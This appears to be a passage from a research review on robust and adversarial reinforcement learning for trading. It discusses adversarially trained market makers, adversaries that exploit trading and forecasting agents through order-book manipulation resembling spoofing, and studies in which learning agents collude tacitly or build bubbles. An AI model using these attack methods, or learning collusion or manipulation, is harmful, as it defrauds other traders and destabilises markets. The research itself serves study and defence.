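These figures come from a market with no drift and the usual flow of orders, so they measure steadiness in normal conditions and do not directly test the claim that adversarial training prepares the agent for bad ones. To test that, Spooner and Savani also ran market makers in random markets, where the variance of wealth rose by 98.1% for makers trained in the fixed market and by 86.0% for those trained in random markets. They state that adversarially trained makers also did better in random and strategic test markets, but their tables cover only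 the fixed market.

### Why drift matters and order flow does not

By controlling the drift, the adversary in effect charges the maker for holding inventory. A drift of 5 against the maker's position costs the maker 0.025 per step for each unit it holds or owes. The maker observes its inventory, so it can learn to reduce this charge by keeping its position small.

Random drift has no such effect. The maker does not observe the drift, and rises and falls cancel out over many episodes, so holding stock costs nothing on average. A maker rewarded only for average wealth therefore has no reason to shed it. This would explain why random training raised the Sharpe ratio by less than 0.1.

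An adversary that controls only A reduces it to 105, which cuts the maker's income by a quarter. But A does not appear in the formulas for the best quotes, so the maker learns nothing new about where to place them. An adversary that controls only k raises it to 1.875, which moves the best quotes from 0.67 to 0.53 on both sides but does not reduce inventory. Spooner and Savani conclude that an adversary is useful only if it controls something related to a source of variability in the maker's wealth, such as inventory.

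Real market makers trade with informed customers, who sell just before the price falls and buy just before it rises, so the price tends to move against the maker's position. The basic model has no informed customers, but an adversary that always turns the drift against the maker adds a stronger version of the same danger.

### How much an ordinary penalty achieves

A maker trained without an adversary in the fixed market reached a Sharpe ratio of 9.36 when its reward included a penalty of 0.01 times its squared inventory. The penalty improved the ratio by about 90% as much as the full adversary did. The adversarially trained maker still earned more on average (65.1 against 63.4) and had a narrower spread (1.44 against 1.60). With a weaker penalty of 0.001, the fixed-trained maker matched that narrower spread and earned slightly more, but its wealth varied more.

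The inventory penalty and the drift adversary work in similar ways, since each lowers the market maker's reward as its inventory, H, grows. The stronger penalty reduces the reward by 0.01·H² per step and the adversary reduces it by 0.025·|H|, amounts that are equal at an inventory of 2.5 units. Spooner and Savani count it as an advantage that cautious behaviour emerged without any penalty in the reward, but the researcher still has to choose a drift limit in place of a penalty size. Spooner and Savani tried only two penalty sizes, and one between them might have closed the remaining gap.

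Adding an adversary to a penalty gave mixed results. In a short version of the study, Spooner and Savani report a strict ordering in which strategic training beats random training and random training beats fixed. But their table has an exception at the 0.01 penalty, where random training gave a Sharpe ratio of 9.54 and strategic training gave 9.43. The adversary helped more when the only penalty was a large one on inventory left at the end of the episode, raising the ratio from 7.25 with fixed training to 8.88.

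The experiment also provides little evidence about hostile traders. The adversary was stronger than a real opponent in some respects, because it controlled the price freely and had access to the maker's inventory. But it was weaker in that it could not use order-book data to deceive the maker, which received none. An agent that reads the order book may have weaknesses that this adversary could not have exposed.

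To check whether either agent could still improve, Spooner and Savani froze each in turn and trained the other against it. Neither changed its policy, which suggests that the market maker was close to unexploitable within the game. Yang and Xu warn that this does not guarantee small losses in markets outside that game.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, rebuilt the experiment with different code and a different learning algorithm. They trained the adversary first and then trained the maker against it. These are their Sharpe ratios in the fixed market:

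| Training | No penalty | Penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.93 | 14.56 |
| Random | 14.79 | 14.70 |
| Adversary controls A | 13.35 | – |
| Adversary controls k | 13.39 | – |
| Adversary controls drift | 15.01 | – |
| Adversary controls all three | 16.54 | 16.15 |

The full adversary again did best, but random training now achieved most of the gain, as did the adversaries that controlled only A or only k, which had been useless in the original. Drift cannot explain that. The maker with fixed training and no penalty seems to be the exception, since adding even a small penalty brought it level with random training. Greater safety also came with a larger loss of average wealth this time, from 66.77 with fixed training to 57.74 with the full adversary, or about 14%.

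The size of these ratios is puzzling. The maker trained against the full adversary earned about 0.8 per trade, which implies about 72 trades per episode. Chance variation in the number of trades should give a standard deviation above 6, but the reported one is 3.49. The rankings within the table are therefore more informative than a comparison with the original figures.

In the 2023 experiment, Wang and colleagues also let the market maker quote on only one side or not at all. This is realistic, because the London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote for only 90% of the trading period. The option made almost no difference. The makers still quoted on both sides more than 95% of the time, and the highest Sharpe ratio rose only from 16.54 to 16.64.

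Yang and Xu's September 2026 experiment is a harder test because, in their simulated market, one trade can set off others and the maker's own trades can move the price. They compared the makers in 19 test markets by average wealth in the worst 10% of episodes, which suits a method meant to limit bad outcomes. The maker trained with their version of Spooner and Savani's method beat the randomly trained maker in nine markets and lost in ten.

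However, Yang and Xu's adversary chooses its values only once, at the start of each episode. Spooner and Savani's chooses at every step, so it can set the price drift against the market maker's position each time the maker's inventory changes. If the original benefit came from the drift responding to inventory, Yang and Xu's version removed most of that response.

Their results also follow a simple pattern:

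| Test markets | Number | Adversarial training better than random |
|---|---|---|
| Upward drift | 6 | 6 |
| No drift, with price impact | 3 | 3 |
| No drift, no price impact | 5 | 0 |
| Downward drift | 5 | 0 |

Yang and Xu attribute the ten defeats to clustered orders, frequent trading combined with strong drift, and the way adversarial training concentrates on a few bad markets. The makers' inventories suggest a simpler explanation for half of them. The randomly trained maker ended its episodes owing about 1.5 units on average, and the adversarially trained maker about 0.5. A trader who owes stock gains when the price falls, so in the five markets with downward drift, the randomly trained maker probably did better because it happened to owe more. The five defeats without drift were narrower, four of them by less than 0.7.

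Yang and Xu's method lets the adversary control six values and gives the maker a neural network with memory, so it can recognise whether a burst of orders is growing or fading. This maker beat the earlier adversarial method in all 19 markets and random training in 18. In the market with usual conditions, its average wealth in the worst 10% of episodes was 14.6, against 9.4 for random training and 8.2 for the earlier method. But Yang and Xu did not train a maker with the same memory in random markets, so the improvement may come mainly from the memory.

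All these market makers learned and traded in markets generated from formulas. In 2020, Spooner and Savani planned to apply their method to models built from market data, and Yang and Xu still list this as future work.

### Adversaries that seek variability

Some researchers combine an adversary with an explicit dislike of risk. Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, train a trader to seek high and steady profit, while its adversary tries to make that profit low and erratic. The trader's objective is

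(1/β)·E[exp(β·total reward)], with β below zero.

For small β, this behaves like average reward minus a multiple of its variance. The trader estimates how much reward each action will bring and revises the estimates after each result. With β = −1, a result 1 better than expected raises the estimate by an amount proportional to 0.63, and a result 1 worse lowers it by an amount proportional to 1.72. The trader also keeps several sets of estimates and avoids actions whose estimates vary across the sets.

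Gao and colleagues proved that one version of their method reaches an equilibrium if one exists and several strong assumptions hold. They did not expect real markets to meet those assumptions, so they tested a simpler version that has no such proof. They used ABIDES, the exchange simulator, to replay real trading in a single stock. Once a second, the trader observed its holdings and the imbalance between buy and sell orders, then placed an order or did nothing.

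| Disturbance in the test | Sharpe ratio, trained without an adversary | Sharpe ratio, trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary from training | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Traders who act at random | 0.95 | 1.07 |

The first row favours the adversarially trained agent, because it had practised against that opponent. Random traders were new to both agents, and against them the advantage was only 12%. Gao and colleagues averaged over 80 runs but give no margins of error for these ratios. Both agents were risk-averse, so this comparison measures what an adversary adds to a trader that is already cautious, unlike the comparison between fixed and strategic training in Spooner and Savani's study. Training against an adversary seems to help, though the evidence comes from one stock.

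### Calculating the worst case

Researchers can also prepare a trading agent for the worst case without training an adversary. They define an *uncertainty set*, a range of ways the market might differ from the training data, and calculate the most harmful one at each step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) uses this approach for price impact. Agents trained on historical prices do not learn about impact, because their orders cannot change those prices.

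Let u be a change in the probabilities of the possible next prices. Its entries must add up to zero, because any probability that one price gains has to come from another. Earlier methods usually allow any u up to a certain size, in any direction. For an agent that is buying, this includes changes that make the price more likely to fall, although a large purchase pushes the price up. The agent therefore prepares for dangers its own order would not cause and may become too cautious. Ma and Huang instead allow every u that satisfies

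Σᵢ ‖u − uᵢ‖ ≤ β.

The points uᵢ are chosen changes, such as a rise after a purchase, and β sets the size of the range. A single point at zero gives the usual symmetrical range. If there are two points and distance is measured in the ordinary way, the range is an ellipse that can stretch in the likely direction of price impact.

For several such ranges, a formula gives the worst change, u*. The agent learns from historical prices as usual, but at each update it subtracts the loss that u* would be expected to cause. Because the formula replaces the adversary's training, the two sides cannot get stuck in a cycle of adapting to each other. The method only covers dangers that the researcher can describe in advance as changes in probability.

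Ma and Huang trained agents on a year of prices and tested them on the period that followed, June to December 2022, with simulated price impact. The table gives Sharpe ratios for shares in Meta and Microsoft and for SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. The momentum strategy follows a fixed rule based on the expectation that recent winners will keep rising.

| Method | Meta | Microsoft | SPY |
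|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | −0.95 | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.74 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| Symmetrical range | −0.28 | −0.82 | 0.17 |
| Elliptical range | 2.48 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

The elliptical method beat the other learning agents on all three assets. Ma and Huang state that it always had the highest ratio, but the momentum rule did slightly better on SPY. In a separate test with portfolios of up to about $200 million, price impact barely changed the final value of the elliptical agent's portfolio, while the ordinary agent's losses from impact grew sharply with portfolio size. All these results come from one six-month period, and Ma and Huang simulated the price impact.

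The Meta results also show that preparing an agent for the wrong dangers can reduce its returns. The ordinary agent made an annualised return of 44.8%, while the agent trained with the symmetrical range lost 5.7%. Ma and Huang acknowledge that their narrower range makes excessive caution less likely but cannot rule it out.

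## The case that trained adversaries show learned trading policies to be exploitable

A trading agent can do well on average and still have a serious weakness. Suppose it earns $100 on an ordinary day but loses $10,000 whenever a certain pattern of orders appears, which happens by chance on one day in 10,000. Its average profit is still about $99 a day, and a year of testing would probably not reveal the problem. A rival able to create the pattern with its own orders could make the agent lose $10,000 every day.

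Training an adversary is a way to search for such patterns. Gleave and colleagues point out that a successful adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If equilibrium play would earn V and the victim earns U against the adversary, its exploitability is at least V − U, and a better adversary might inflict a larger loss. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, because the adversary may have searched badly.

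### The blocker that never stood up

The best-known evidence comes from simulated sport. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat robots that other researchers had trained by *self-play*, in which agents improve by competing against earlier versions of their opponents. The robots had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long, and was rewarded only at the end of each game, based on whether it won or lost.

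In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker, played by the adversary, and cross a finish line. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions and never learned to stand up, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the game with a "masked" runner, whose input always showed the blocker in the same typical starting position, wherever it really was.

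| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

The masked runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by obstructing it. Extra information never harms an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore it, but it made this runner easier for the adversary to defeat.

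The results also show that a ranking based on ordinary contests can mislead. The normal runner did better than the masked one against ordinary blockers but much worse against the adversary. Similarly, the trading agent with the best record against ordinary traders may not be the safest against a hostile one.

### Unfamiliar observations

Gleave and colleagues argue that the adversary wins by putting the victim in situations unlike those it met in training, where its policy has learned nothing useful. To test this, they recorded the activity inside each victim's neural network while it played an ordinary opponent and fitted a statistical model to the recordings. They then used the model to calculate how probable the network's activity was when the victim played other opponents. The activity was least probable when the victim played the adversary.

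Unfamiliarity alone rarely made the victim lose in the running task or in sumo wrestling, however. Opponents that moved at random produced activity almost as improbable, but they won less than 1% of games, as did opponents that did not move at all. The adversary had found the particular unfamiliar positions that the victim handled badly. In a third game, a penalty shoot-out, random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time, so the kickers had weaknesses that could be exploited without a search.

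Self-play can leave such gaps because competent opponents rarely lie on the ground and wave their limbs, so a policy gets little training against that behavior. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) add a theoretical reason in *SUB-PLAY*. Self-play is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in finite training, and policies that are not in equilibrium can be exploited. An equilibrium is also very hard to compute when many agents compete.

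Ma and colleagues' own experiments address a practical difficulty: attackers often see only part of what is going on, as in financial markets, one of the paper's examples. Their attacker learns a separate policy for each number of opponents it might see, shares experience between these policies, and switches between them during play. It outperformed the earlier attack method in two simulated team games, one of them a predator-prey game, so an attacker does not need a complete view to find a weakness.

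Gleave and colleagues also expected a victim to be more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. They compared sumo between humanoid robots, where the opponent's joint positions take up 24 of those numbers, with sumo between four-legged "ants", where they take up 15. The adversary won far less often with the ants. This is only one comparison, and the ants differ in other ways, such as being harder to topple. Even among the humanoids, the adversary clearly succeeded against only one of three victims.

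If the explanation is right, the amount of market data an agent reads should affect how easy it is to attack. Spooner and Savani's market maker reads no market data, while the trading agents that Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked observe 45 numbers. Forty of these are the prices and sizes of the ten best bids and ten best asks, which other traders can change by placing orders.

An undated replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, supports the main result, but its evidence for the masking explanation is strongest in the running game. Its adversary won 71% of the running games and failed against the ants. Masking again protected the runner, which won over 99% of games against the adversary, but did not give the same protection in the other games. The replication kept the opponent's position fixed relative to the victim, so the opponent seemed to move whenever the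 victim did, and the masked victims became poor players in general.

### What retraining the victim fixed

Gleave and colleagues next trained the runner further against its adversary, a step called *fine-tuning*. The adversary's share of wins fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. A second version, which faced the adversary in some games and an ordinary blocker in others, lost less of that ability. The ordinary blocker beat this version 57% of the time, up from just under half before fine-tuning.

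They then froze both fine-tuned runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had and could also beat the original runner. Fine-tuning had therefore removed one weakness but left the runners exploitable.

Fine-tuning did change the kind of attack that worked. The first adversary made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay down in its path and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning protects an agent against being confused, and that training against a larger and more varied set of adversaries might work better. Similarly, a market attacker who could no longer mislead an agent with the order book would have to outbid it or move the price against it, which usually costs more. Researchers later tested repeated retraining more rigorously with Go-playing programs.

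### The same idea in a simulated stock market

In 2023, Ataiefard and Hemmati used the method to attack three trading agents in ABIDES, the simulated stock exchange. The first was a standard learning agent. The second was an *ensemble* that combined three learning algorithms and used whichever was performing best. The third, developed by an industrial partner, performed better than the other two, but its details are confidential.

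The agents traded in three versions of the market, each with a single market maker and a different mix of traders who act at random and traders who follow price trends. For each version, Ataiefard and Hemmati simulated 50 trading days with and without the adversary, which started with the same amount of money as its victim. The table averages their results over the three markets.

| | Standard agent | Ensemble | Industrial agent |
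|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's mean reward, no attack | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Victim's mean reward, under attack | −0.91 | −0.62 | −0.61 |
| Change in the victim's action probabilities | 45% | 29% | 21% |
| Fall in the victim's cumulative returns | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| Adversary's loss, as a share of its budget | 17% | 26% | 40% |

The victim's mean reward, averaged over all nine combinations of agent and market, fell from 0.623 to −0.711. Statistical tests showed that the drop was far too large to be due to chance. The adversary could manipulate every agent, though the better ones were harder to manipulate and cost the adversary more.

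Ataiefard and Hemmati also found that 10% to 18% of the damage came from trades between the adversary and its victim. They infer that the victims lost because they made bad decisions when the adversary changed the order book into something they had not met in training, not because the adversary was a better trader. Gleave and colleagues gave the same explanation for the robots.

### Did the orders confuse the victims?

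The small share of direct trades doesn't establish this, because a trader can harm another without trading with it or confusing it. If the victim holds 100 shares and the adversary pushes the price down five cents by selling to others, the victim loses $5 even if its decisions stay the same. In ABIDES, trend-following traders might then sell too and push the price down further.

The agents whose action probabilities changed most also lost the largest share of their returns, which is some evidence that the victims' decisions mattered. But the standard agent was the weakest of the three to begin with and might have suffered most from any disturbance.

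Gleave and colleagues could separate confusion from physical interference because they tested random opponents, motionless opponents and masked victims. Ataiefard and Hemmati tested neither an adversary that places random orders nor an ordinary competitor that trades for its own profit. Either test would have shown how much of the damage depended on the adversary learning to attack.

They could also have adapted the masking test. A masked trading agent would see the order book from the simulation without the adversary but trade at prices from the simulation with the adversary. If the masked agent lost as much as the normal victim, the adversary was causing the losses through prices. If it lost much less, the losses probably came from the victim's reaction to the altered order book.

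### How large and how cheap was the attack?

The study's abstract reports that the attack reduced the three agents' profits by 139.4%, 93.7% and 85.5%, larger than the fall in cumulative returns. These percentages are averages of the reduction at each step. The text says they come from the best of the 50 episodes, but the table of results calls them averages over all 50.

Averaging percentages over steps can exaggerate a loss. Suppose an agent would have earned 1 cent in one step and 10 cents in the next, but under attack it loses 2 cents and then earns 9. Its returns fall by 300% in the first step and 10% in the second, an average of 155%, but its total falls by only 36%, from 11 cents to 7. The cumulative figures of 88%, 74% and 67% therefore measure the damage better.

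These falls in returns are also difficult to reconcile with the negative rewards. The standard and ensemble agents' rewards are changes in wealth, so they should add up to the day's profit, and a negative average means that the agent lost money. But in eight of the nine combinations, returns fell by less than 100% even on the most damaging day, which means that the agent still made a profit. The published rewards may be on a different scale from the profits, or the study may have calculated "returns" in a way it does not describe. Either way, the fall to −0.711 is not good evidence that the victims ended up losing money.

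The figures don't support the claim that the attack was cheap either. For the industrial agent, Ataiefard and Hemmati compare the victim's loss of 66.82% with the adversary's loss of 40.02% and conclude that the adversary used much less money. But the victim's loss is a share of its returns, while the adversary's is a share of its starting budget. If each began the day with $100,000 and the victim would normally earn $1,000, the attack would cost the victim $668 and the adversary $40,020, or about $60 for every dollar of harm.

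The attack would cost the adversary less than its victim only if the victim earned more than a certain share of its starting money in a normal day. That share is 60% for the industrial agent, 35% for the ensemble and 19% for the standard agent. Returns that high would be extraordinary in a real market. An attacker that loses more than its victim can still reveal a weakness to the victim's developers, who lose no real money when they run the attack in simulation.

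The adversary also had information that a market does not publish: the victim's action probabilities, which were used in the adversary's reward, and the profit from each of the victim's actions. An outsider that could tell which orders were the victim's might be able to estimate the probabilities by watching the victim for long enough and training a copy of its policy.

Ataiefard and Hemmati suggest using the adversary to develop a defence, or training a system to warn traders and exchanges of unusual orders, but they did not test any defence. Their study does not show whether fine-tuning would help a trading agent as much as it helped Gleave and colleagues' runner.

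### A test with random orders

An earlier study of price forecasts did include random orders. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) trained programs to predict whether a share price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The programs did not learn to trade, but automated traders often rely on forecasts like these.

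Each program received one minute of a *size-weighted average*, which combines the ten best bids and asks and gives more weight to prices with more shares on offer:

average price = Σ(price × shares) / Σ(shares).

A trader can change this average without making a trade. If buyers want 1,000 shares at $1.50 and sellers offer 1,000 at $1.53, the average is $1.515. An offer to sell 100 more at $1.53 raises it by about 0.07 cents.

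Goldblum and colleagues added orders to historical records from the Nasdaq exchange. They chose some at random. For others, they calculated which small changes would do most to make a program's forecast wrong. The results for Ford shares were as follows, with changes in percentage points:

| Forecasting program | Normal accuracy | Change with random orders | Change with optimised orders |
|---|---|---|---|
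| Linear formula | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 |
| Neural network | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 |
| Neural network with memory | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 |

The random orders would have required more than $2 million if all had been filled. The optimised orders required about $10,000 to $27,000 on average and made up less than half a percent of the shares on offer. The programs could tolerate far larger amounts of ordinary noise, so the attack worked because of how Goldblum and colleagues chose the orders. The robots similarly succeeded against random opponents but failed against trained ones.

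Guessing would have been right 33.3% of the time, so even the best of these programs had found only a faint pattern in the data, and a small change may be enough to reverse a forecast based on one. Programs for Nvidia shares were much harder to fool, losing at most about 8 points. Nvidia cost around $180 a share, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less, so an attacker with a limited budget could adjust the average only in large steps.

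Goldblum and colleagues did not consider the optimised attack a realistic threat, because the attacker had to know the correct forecast, the details of the program, and the state of the order book for the whole minute in advance. They designed a second attack, a fixed sequence of orders calculated from past data that the attacker could use at any time. A sequence calculated using the ordinary neural network also turned 40% of the other network's correct forecasts into the wrong forecast the attacker wanted.

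The sequence of orders worked on a program whose details the attacker did not know, which suggests that different programs learn similar weaknesses. It also resembled *spoofing*, which means placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand and is illegal in the United States. But the experiment used historical market data, which could not react to the added orders, and it measured wrong forecasts rather than lost money.

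### Altering the data

Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, carried out observation attacks on two trading agents, using full knowledge of their networks. When they attacked a simple agent at every opportunity, about two thirds of attempts changed its decision. Against a more realistic agent, only 6 of 242 attempts made it switch between buying, selling and waiting, though its reward still fell. That agent could choose from 180 combinations of trade size and price limits, so some of the other attempts may have changed how much it traded. *Taking Over the Stock Market* showed that one precalculated change to the data could mislead three different forecasting models, even when the attacker did not know their details. Both attacks require tampering with a trader's data, which Ataiefard and Hemmati consider almost impossible on major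 exchanges, so their adversary has to trade instead.

### Weaknesses that do not come from learning

More recent trading studies have examined other kinds of opponents. Yang and Xu's adversary places no orders, and Wang and colleagues' hostile market maker harms its rival by offering better prices. Better prices would also hurt a market maker that follows a fixed rule, so such an attack's success does not show that learned policies are especially fragile.

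A fixed rule can also be easy to exploit because it is predictable. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) considers a trader who splits a large order into smaller ones and spreads them evenly over time, a common way to reduce price impact. A market maker that notices the pattern can anticipate the remaining orders and raise its selling price before each purchase. The study recreates this situation in a simulated order book with a learning market maker. It first tests whether the market maker profits from the large order without special training, then trains it alongside the trader. During that training, the market maker is told whether a large order is in progress and whether the trader is buying or selling, which a real market maker would have to infer from the orders it sees.

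## The case that learning agents which exploit others make markets less stable

A profit-seeking exploiter harms other traders by using or provoking their mistakes, and it can learn to do this without being rewarded for hurting them. People who worry about market stability argue that the exploiter's trades also move prices, other traders react, and a small disturbance may grow into a bubble or a crash. These two claims need separate evidence, because an agent can profit from someone's mistake without disturbing the market.

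### A market maker that knows a large order is coming

An experiment in *When AI Trading Agents Compete* offers a test of the first step. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye trained a learning market maker alongside a trader splitting up a large order, then tested it on 20 large purchases and 20 large sales. The table shows the trader's cost, which is the gap between the price when the order began and the average price the trader got, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

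| | Large purchase | Large sale |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's Sharpe ratio before the order | 39.63 | 38.18 |
| Maker's Sharpe ratio during the order | 150.43 | −4.96 |
| Trader's cost without the maker | 7.05 | 10.36 |
| Trader's cost with the maker | 0.24 | 2.31 |

These Sharpe ratios are far above any real trader achieves, so only the differences between them are informative. The trader paid less with the maker in the market than without it, even though the maker's ratio almost quadrupled during large purchases, which looks like successful exploitation.

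Part of that saving may come from the design of the test, because the order seems to have run for 150 seconds instead of 300 when the maker was present. Price impact in this market grows with the square root of the quantity traded, so an order half the size should cost about 30% less, or roughly 5.0 and 7.3 basis points. The remaining saving is large. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the maker learned a strategy that steadied prices, perhaps by giving the trader more offers to trade against.

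It is also doubtful that the maker learned to anticipate the order. A maker that knows a large purchase is coming should build up stock, and one that knows a large sale is coming should sell it. This maker stocked up in both cases, typically holding six units during purchases and four during sales, compared with none when there was no large order. Stock gains value when a purchase pushes the price up and loses value when a sale pushes it down, which would explain both the 150.43 and the −4.96 even if the maker had no skill in exploiting the trader. With more training, the typical holding fell to two units in both cases, but Jafree and colleagues used the earlier version for their tests.

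The trader placing the large order can even have the advantage over the market maker. A market maker without the special training had Sharpe ratios of about −96 and −92 when trading against an order that traded nearly twice as much per second as the rest of the market combined.

### Learning to hold back

The trader with the large order follows a schedule and barely reacts to the market maker. Markets become more complicated when several learning agents react to each other. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes experiments on such markets that he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their agents use *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), is the total profit the agent expects from taking action a in situation s. After every trade, the agent moves the estimate towards the latest result. In its standard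 form, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)).

Here r is the immediate profit, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The number γ is the weight on future profit and η is the weight on new experience. With η = 0.1, an estimate of 10 followed by a result of 20 becomes 11. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and tries other actions less often as training goes on.

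In the first set of experiments, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, had several learning agents trade as speculators with information about an asset's value. Such speculators would all earn more if they all traded less aggressively, and the agents often learned to hold back in this way without communicating. When there was little random trading in the market, each agent learned that pushing the price past a certain threshold led the others to trade aggressively, which reduced its future profit. When there was a lot of random trading, a few unlucky losses taught the agents to avoid aggressive trading even though it would have been profitable. This collusion did not arise when the amount of random trading was moderate. Where it did arise, the market became less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price, and prices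 reflected less information. Other traders were worse off, but this is a loss of market quality and not a source of bubbles or crashes.

### A bubble without an agreement

The evidence on stability comes from a second set of experiments. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators. In the simulations, learning agents take the speculators' places. The speculators trade with *feedback traders*, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen. The market also has *arbitrageurs*, who sell when the price is above the asset's value and buy when it is below, but they are constrained and cannot always bring the price back to that value.

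A simplified example shows why these assumptions matter. It has the same groups of traders but is much simpler than the model in the experiments. Suppose the asset is worth v = 100 cents. The arbitrageurs owe α units for each cent by which the price p exceeds v. The feedback traders hold β units for each cent by which the price rose in the previous step. If the speculators hold s units, supply and demand balance when

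s + β·(previous rise) = α·(p − v).

Let α = 1. The speculators buy ten units, which raises the price to 110. In the next step, the feedback traders respond by buying 10β units while the speculators sell everything they hold, so the price becomes 100 + 10β. Finally, everyone settles at the true value of 100. The table gives each group's profit in cents.

| β | Price when speculators sell | Speculators | Feedback traders | Arbitrageurs |
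|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | −50 | −25 | 75 |
| 1 | 110 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 115 | 50 | −225 | 175 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | −400 | 300 |

The speculators' profit is (s²/α)·(β/α − 1), so they gain only if β is greater than α, meaning that feedback trading is strong enough to outweigh the arbitrageurs. They can then profit from a bubble even though the asset's value hasn't changed. At β = 1.5, they cost the feedback traders 225 cents but receive only 50 of those cents themselves.

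In Dou's experiments, too, when feedback trading was strong, the agents settled on strategies that create and exploit bubbles. They could also create negative bubbles, in which the price falls below the asset's value before recovering.

The agents needed a more advanced form of learning than in the collusion experiments. Goldstein calls the basic method "reactive", because the agent responds to the results of past actions. A *planning* agent also anticipates how its actions will change the market it faces later. In the example, buying at 110 an asset worth 100 makes sense only to an agent that expects the rise to attract other buyers. A reactive agent could learn this, since its estimates include future profit, but it would have to happen on the whole sequence of trades by chance often enough to learn its value. In Goldstein's comparison, only the planning agents pushed the price up by much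 more than the asset's value had risen and then brought it back.

### How the agents coordinate

A bubble is more profitable when speculators build it together. In the example, their combined profit grows with the square of the total quantity they buy. With β = 1.5, two speculators who buy five units each earn 25 cents apiece, but one who buys five units alone earns 12.5 cents.

However, colluding on a bubble is harder than ordinary collusion, in which companies that keep prices high can start a price war to punish one that cheats. Dou gives two reasons. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell at the high price just before the others and leave them to bear the fall, so a plan to wait is hard to keep to. And if a speculator refuses to help at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others have little to punish it with.

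The planning agents overcame both difficulties using only what they could learn from trading. They did not send each other messages, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. A price trigger is a threshold at which an agent changes its behaviour. Goldstein notes that sustaining a bubble takes more than the simpler triggers used in the collusion experiments, because the agents have to coordinate a whole path of prices, not just one level of restraint.

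Regulators usually look for communication or intent when they investigate collusion. Human traders find it hard to coordinate without talking to each other. If learning agents can coordinate just by watching prices, a bubble could form without leaving the evidence that investigators normally seek.

### How much less stable?

Goldstein reports that the agents' trading makes prices more volatile and the market more fragile, but he gives no figure for the increase, so it is unclear whether the effect is small or large. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of the bubble as a "crash-like reversal" caused by the agents selling together.

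Goldstein also argues that these results should carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people do, because people may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory, whereas a learning agent cannot tell the difference. This is a fair point about the agents, but not about the other traders in the simulation. The researchers chose how strongly the feedback traders respond to a price rise and how much the arbitrageurs can trade. In the simplified example, lowering β from 1.5 to 0.5 turns the speculators' 50-cent gain into a 50-cent loss, so the same agent would learn to create bubbles in the first market and leave prices alone in the second. Deciding which market is closer to reality requires evidence about real traders, which the simulation cannot provide.

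Economists had already found that rational human speculators can stabilise or destabilise prices, depending on such assumptions. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing*, a paper from about 2012, sets out a general model with informed speculators, feedback traders and passive investors. Its special cases include a widely cited older model in which speculation destabilises prices and an example in which speculation stabilises them. Speculators who act early on good news can start a bubble, but they can also bring the price to its new value sooner.

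### Manipulation by a single learner

Some learning agents manipulate prices without partners. The agent in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* trades among retail investors who follow the herd. It learned to repeat a cycle of building up a holding, pushing the price, and selling out. A network with only 162 parameters and no memory was enough. It earned an average return of 50% over 20 test runs, compared with 40% for a network with memory and the same amount of training. This kind of manipulation therefore doesn't require a particularly sophisticated agent, at least in a simple market.

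The study's cycles depend on the assumption, stated in its title, that price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* also finds manipulation in a market where impact is permanent and not proportional to order size. Such assumptions can matter even when there is no other trader to mislead.

Suppose that each order for n units permanently moves the price by √n cents, and that traders trade at the price after the move. Starting from a price of 100 cents, a trader buys nine units one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by one cent, so the trader pays 101, 102 and so on up to 109, or 945 cents in total. Selling all nine at once lowers the price by only three cents, to 106, and brings in 954. The trader has made nine cents although no other trader made a mistake. If impact were proportional to order size,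 the sale would return the price to 100 and the trader would lose 45 cents.

A learning agent in the first market would be exploiting the formula for prices, not other people. Real price impact does not seem to follow that formula. In both the simulated order book that Jafree and colleagues use and the trading data they compare it with, impact grows with the square root of the total quantity traded so far, however many pieces the trader splits it into, and fades afterwards. If the nine purchases together raised the price by only √9, or three cents, and the sale lowered it by the same amount, the trader would lose about 19 cents.

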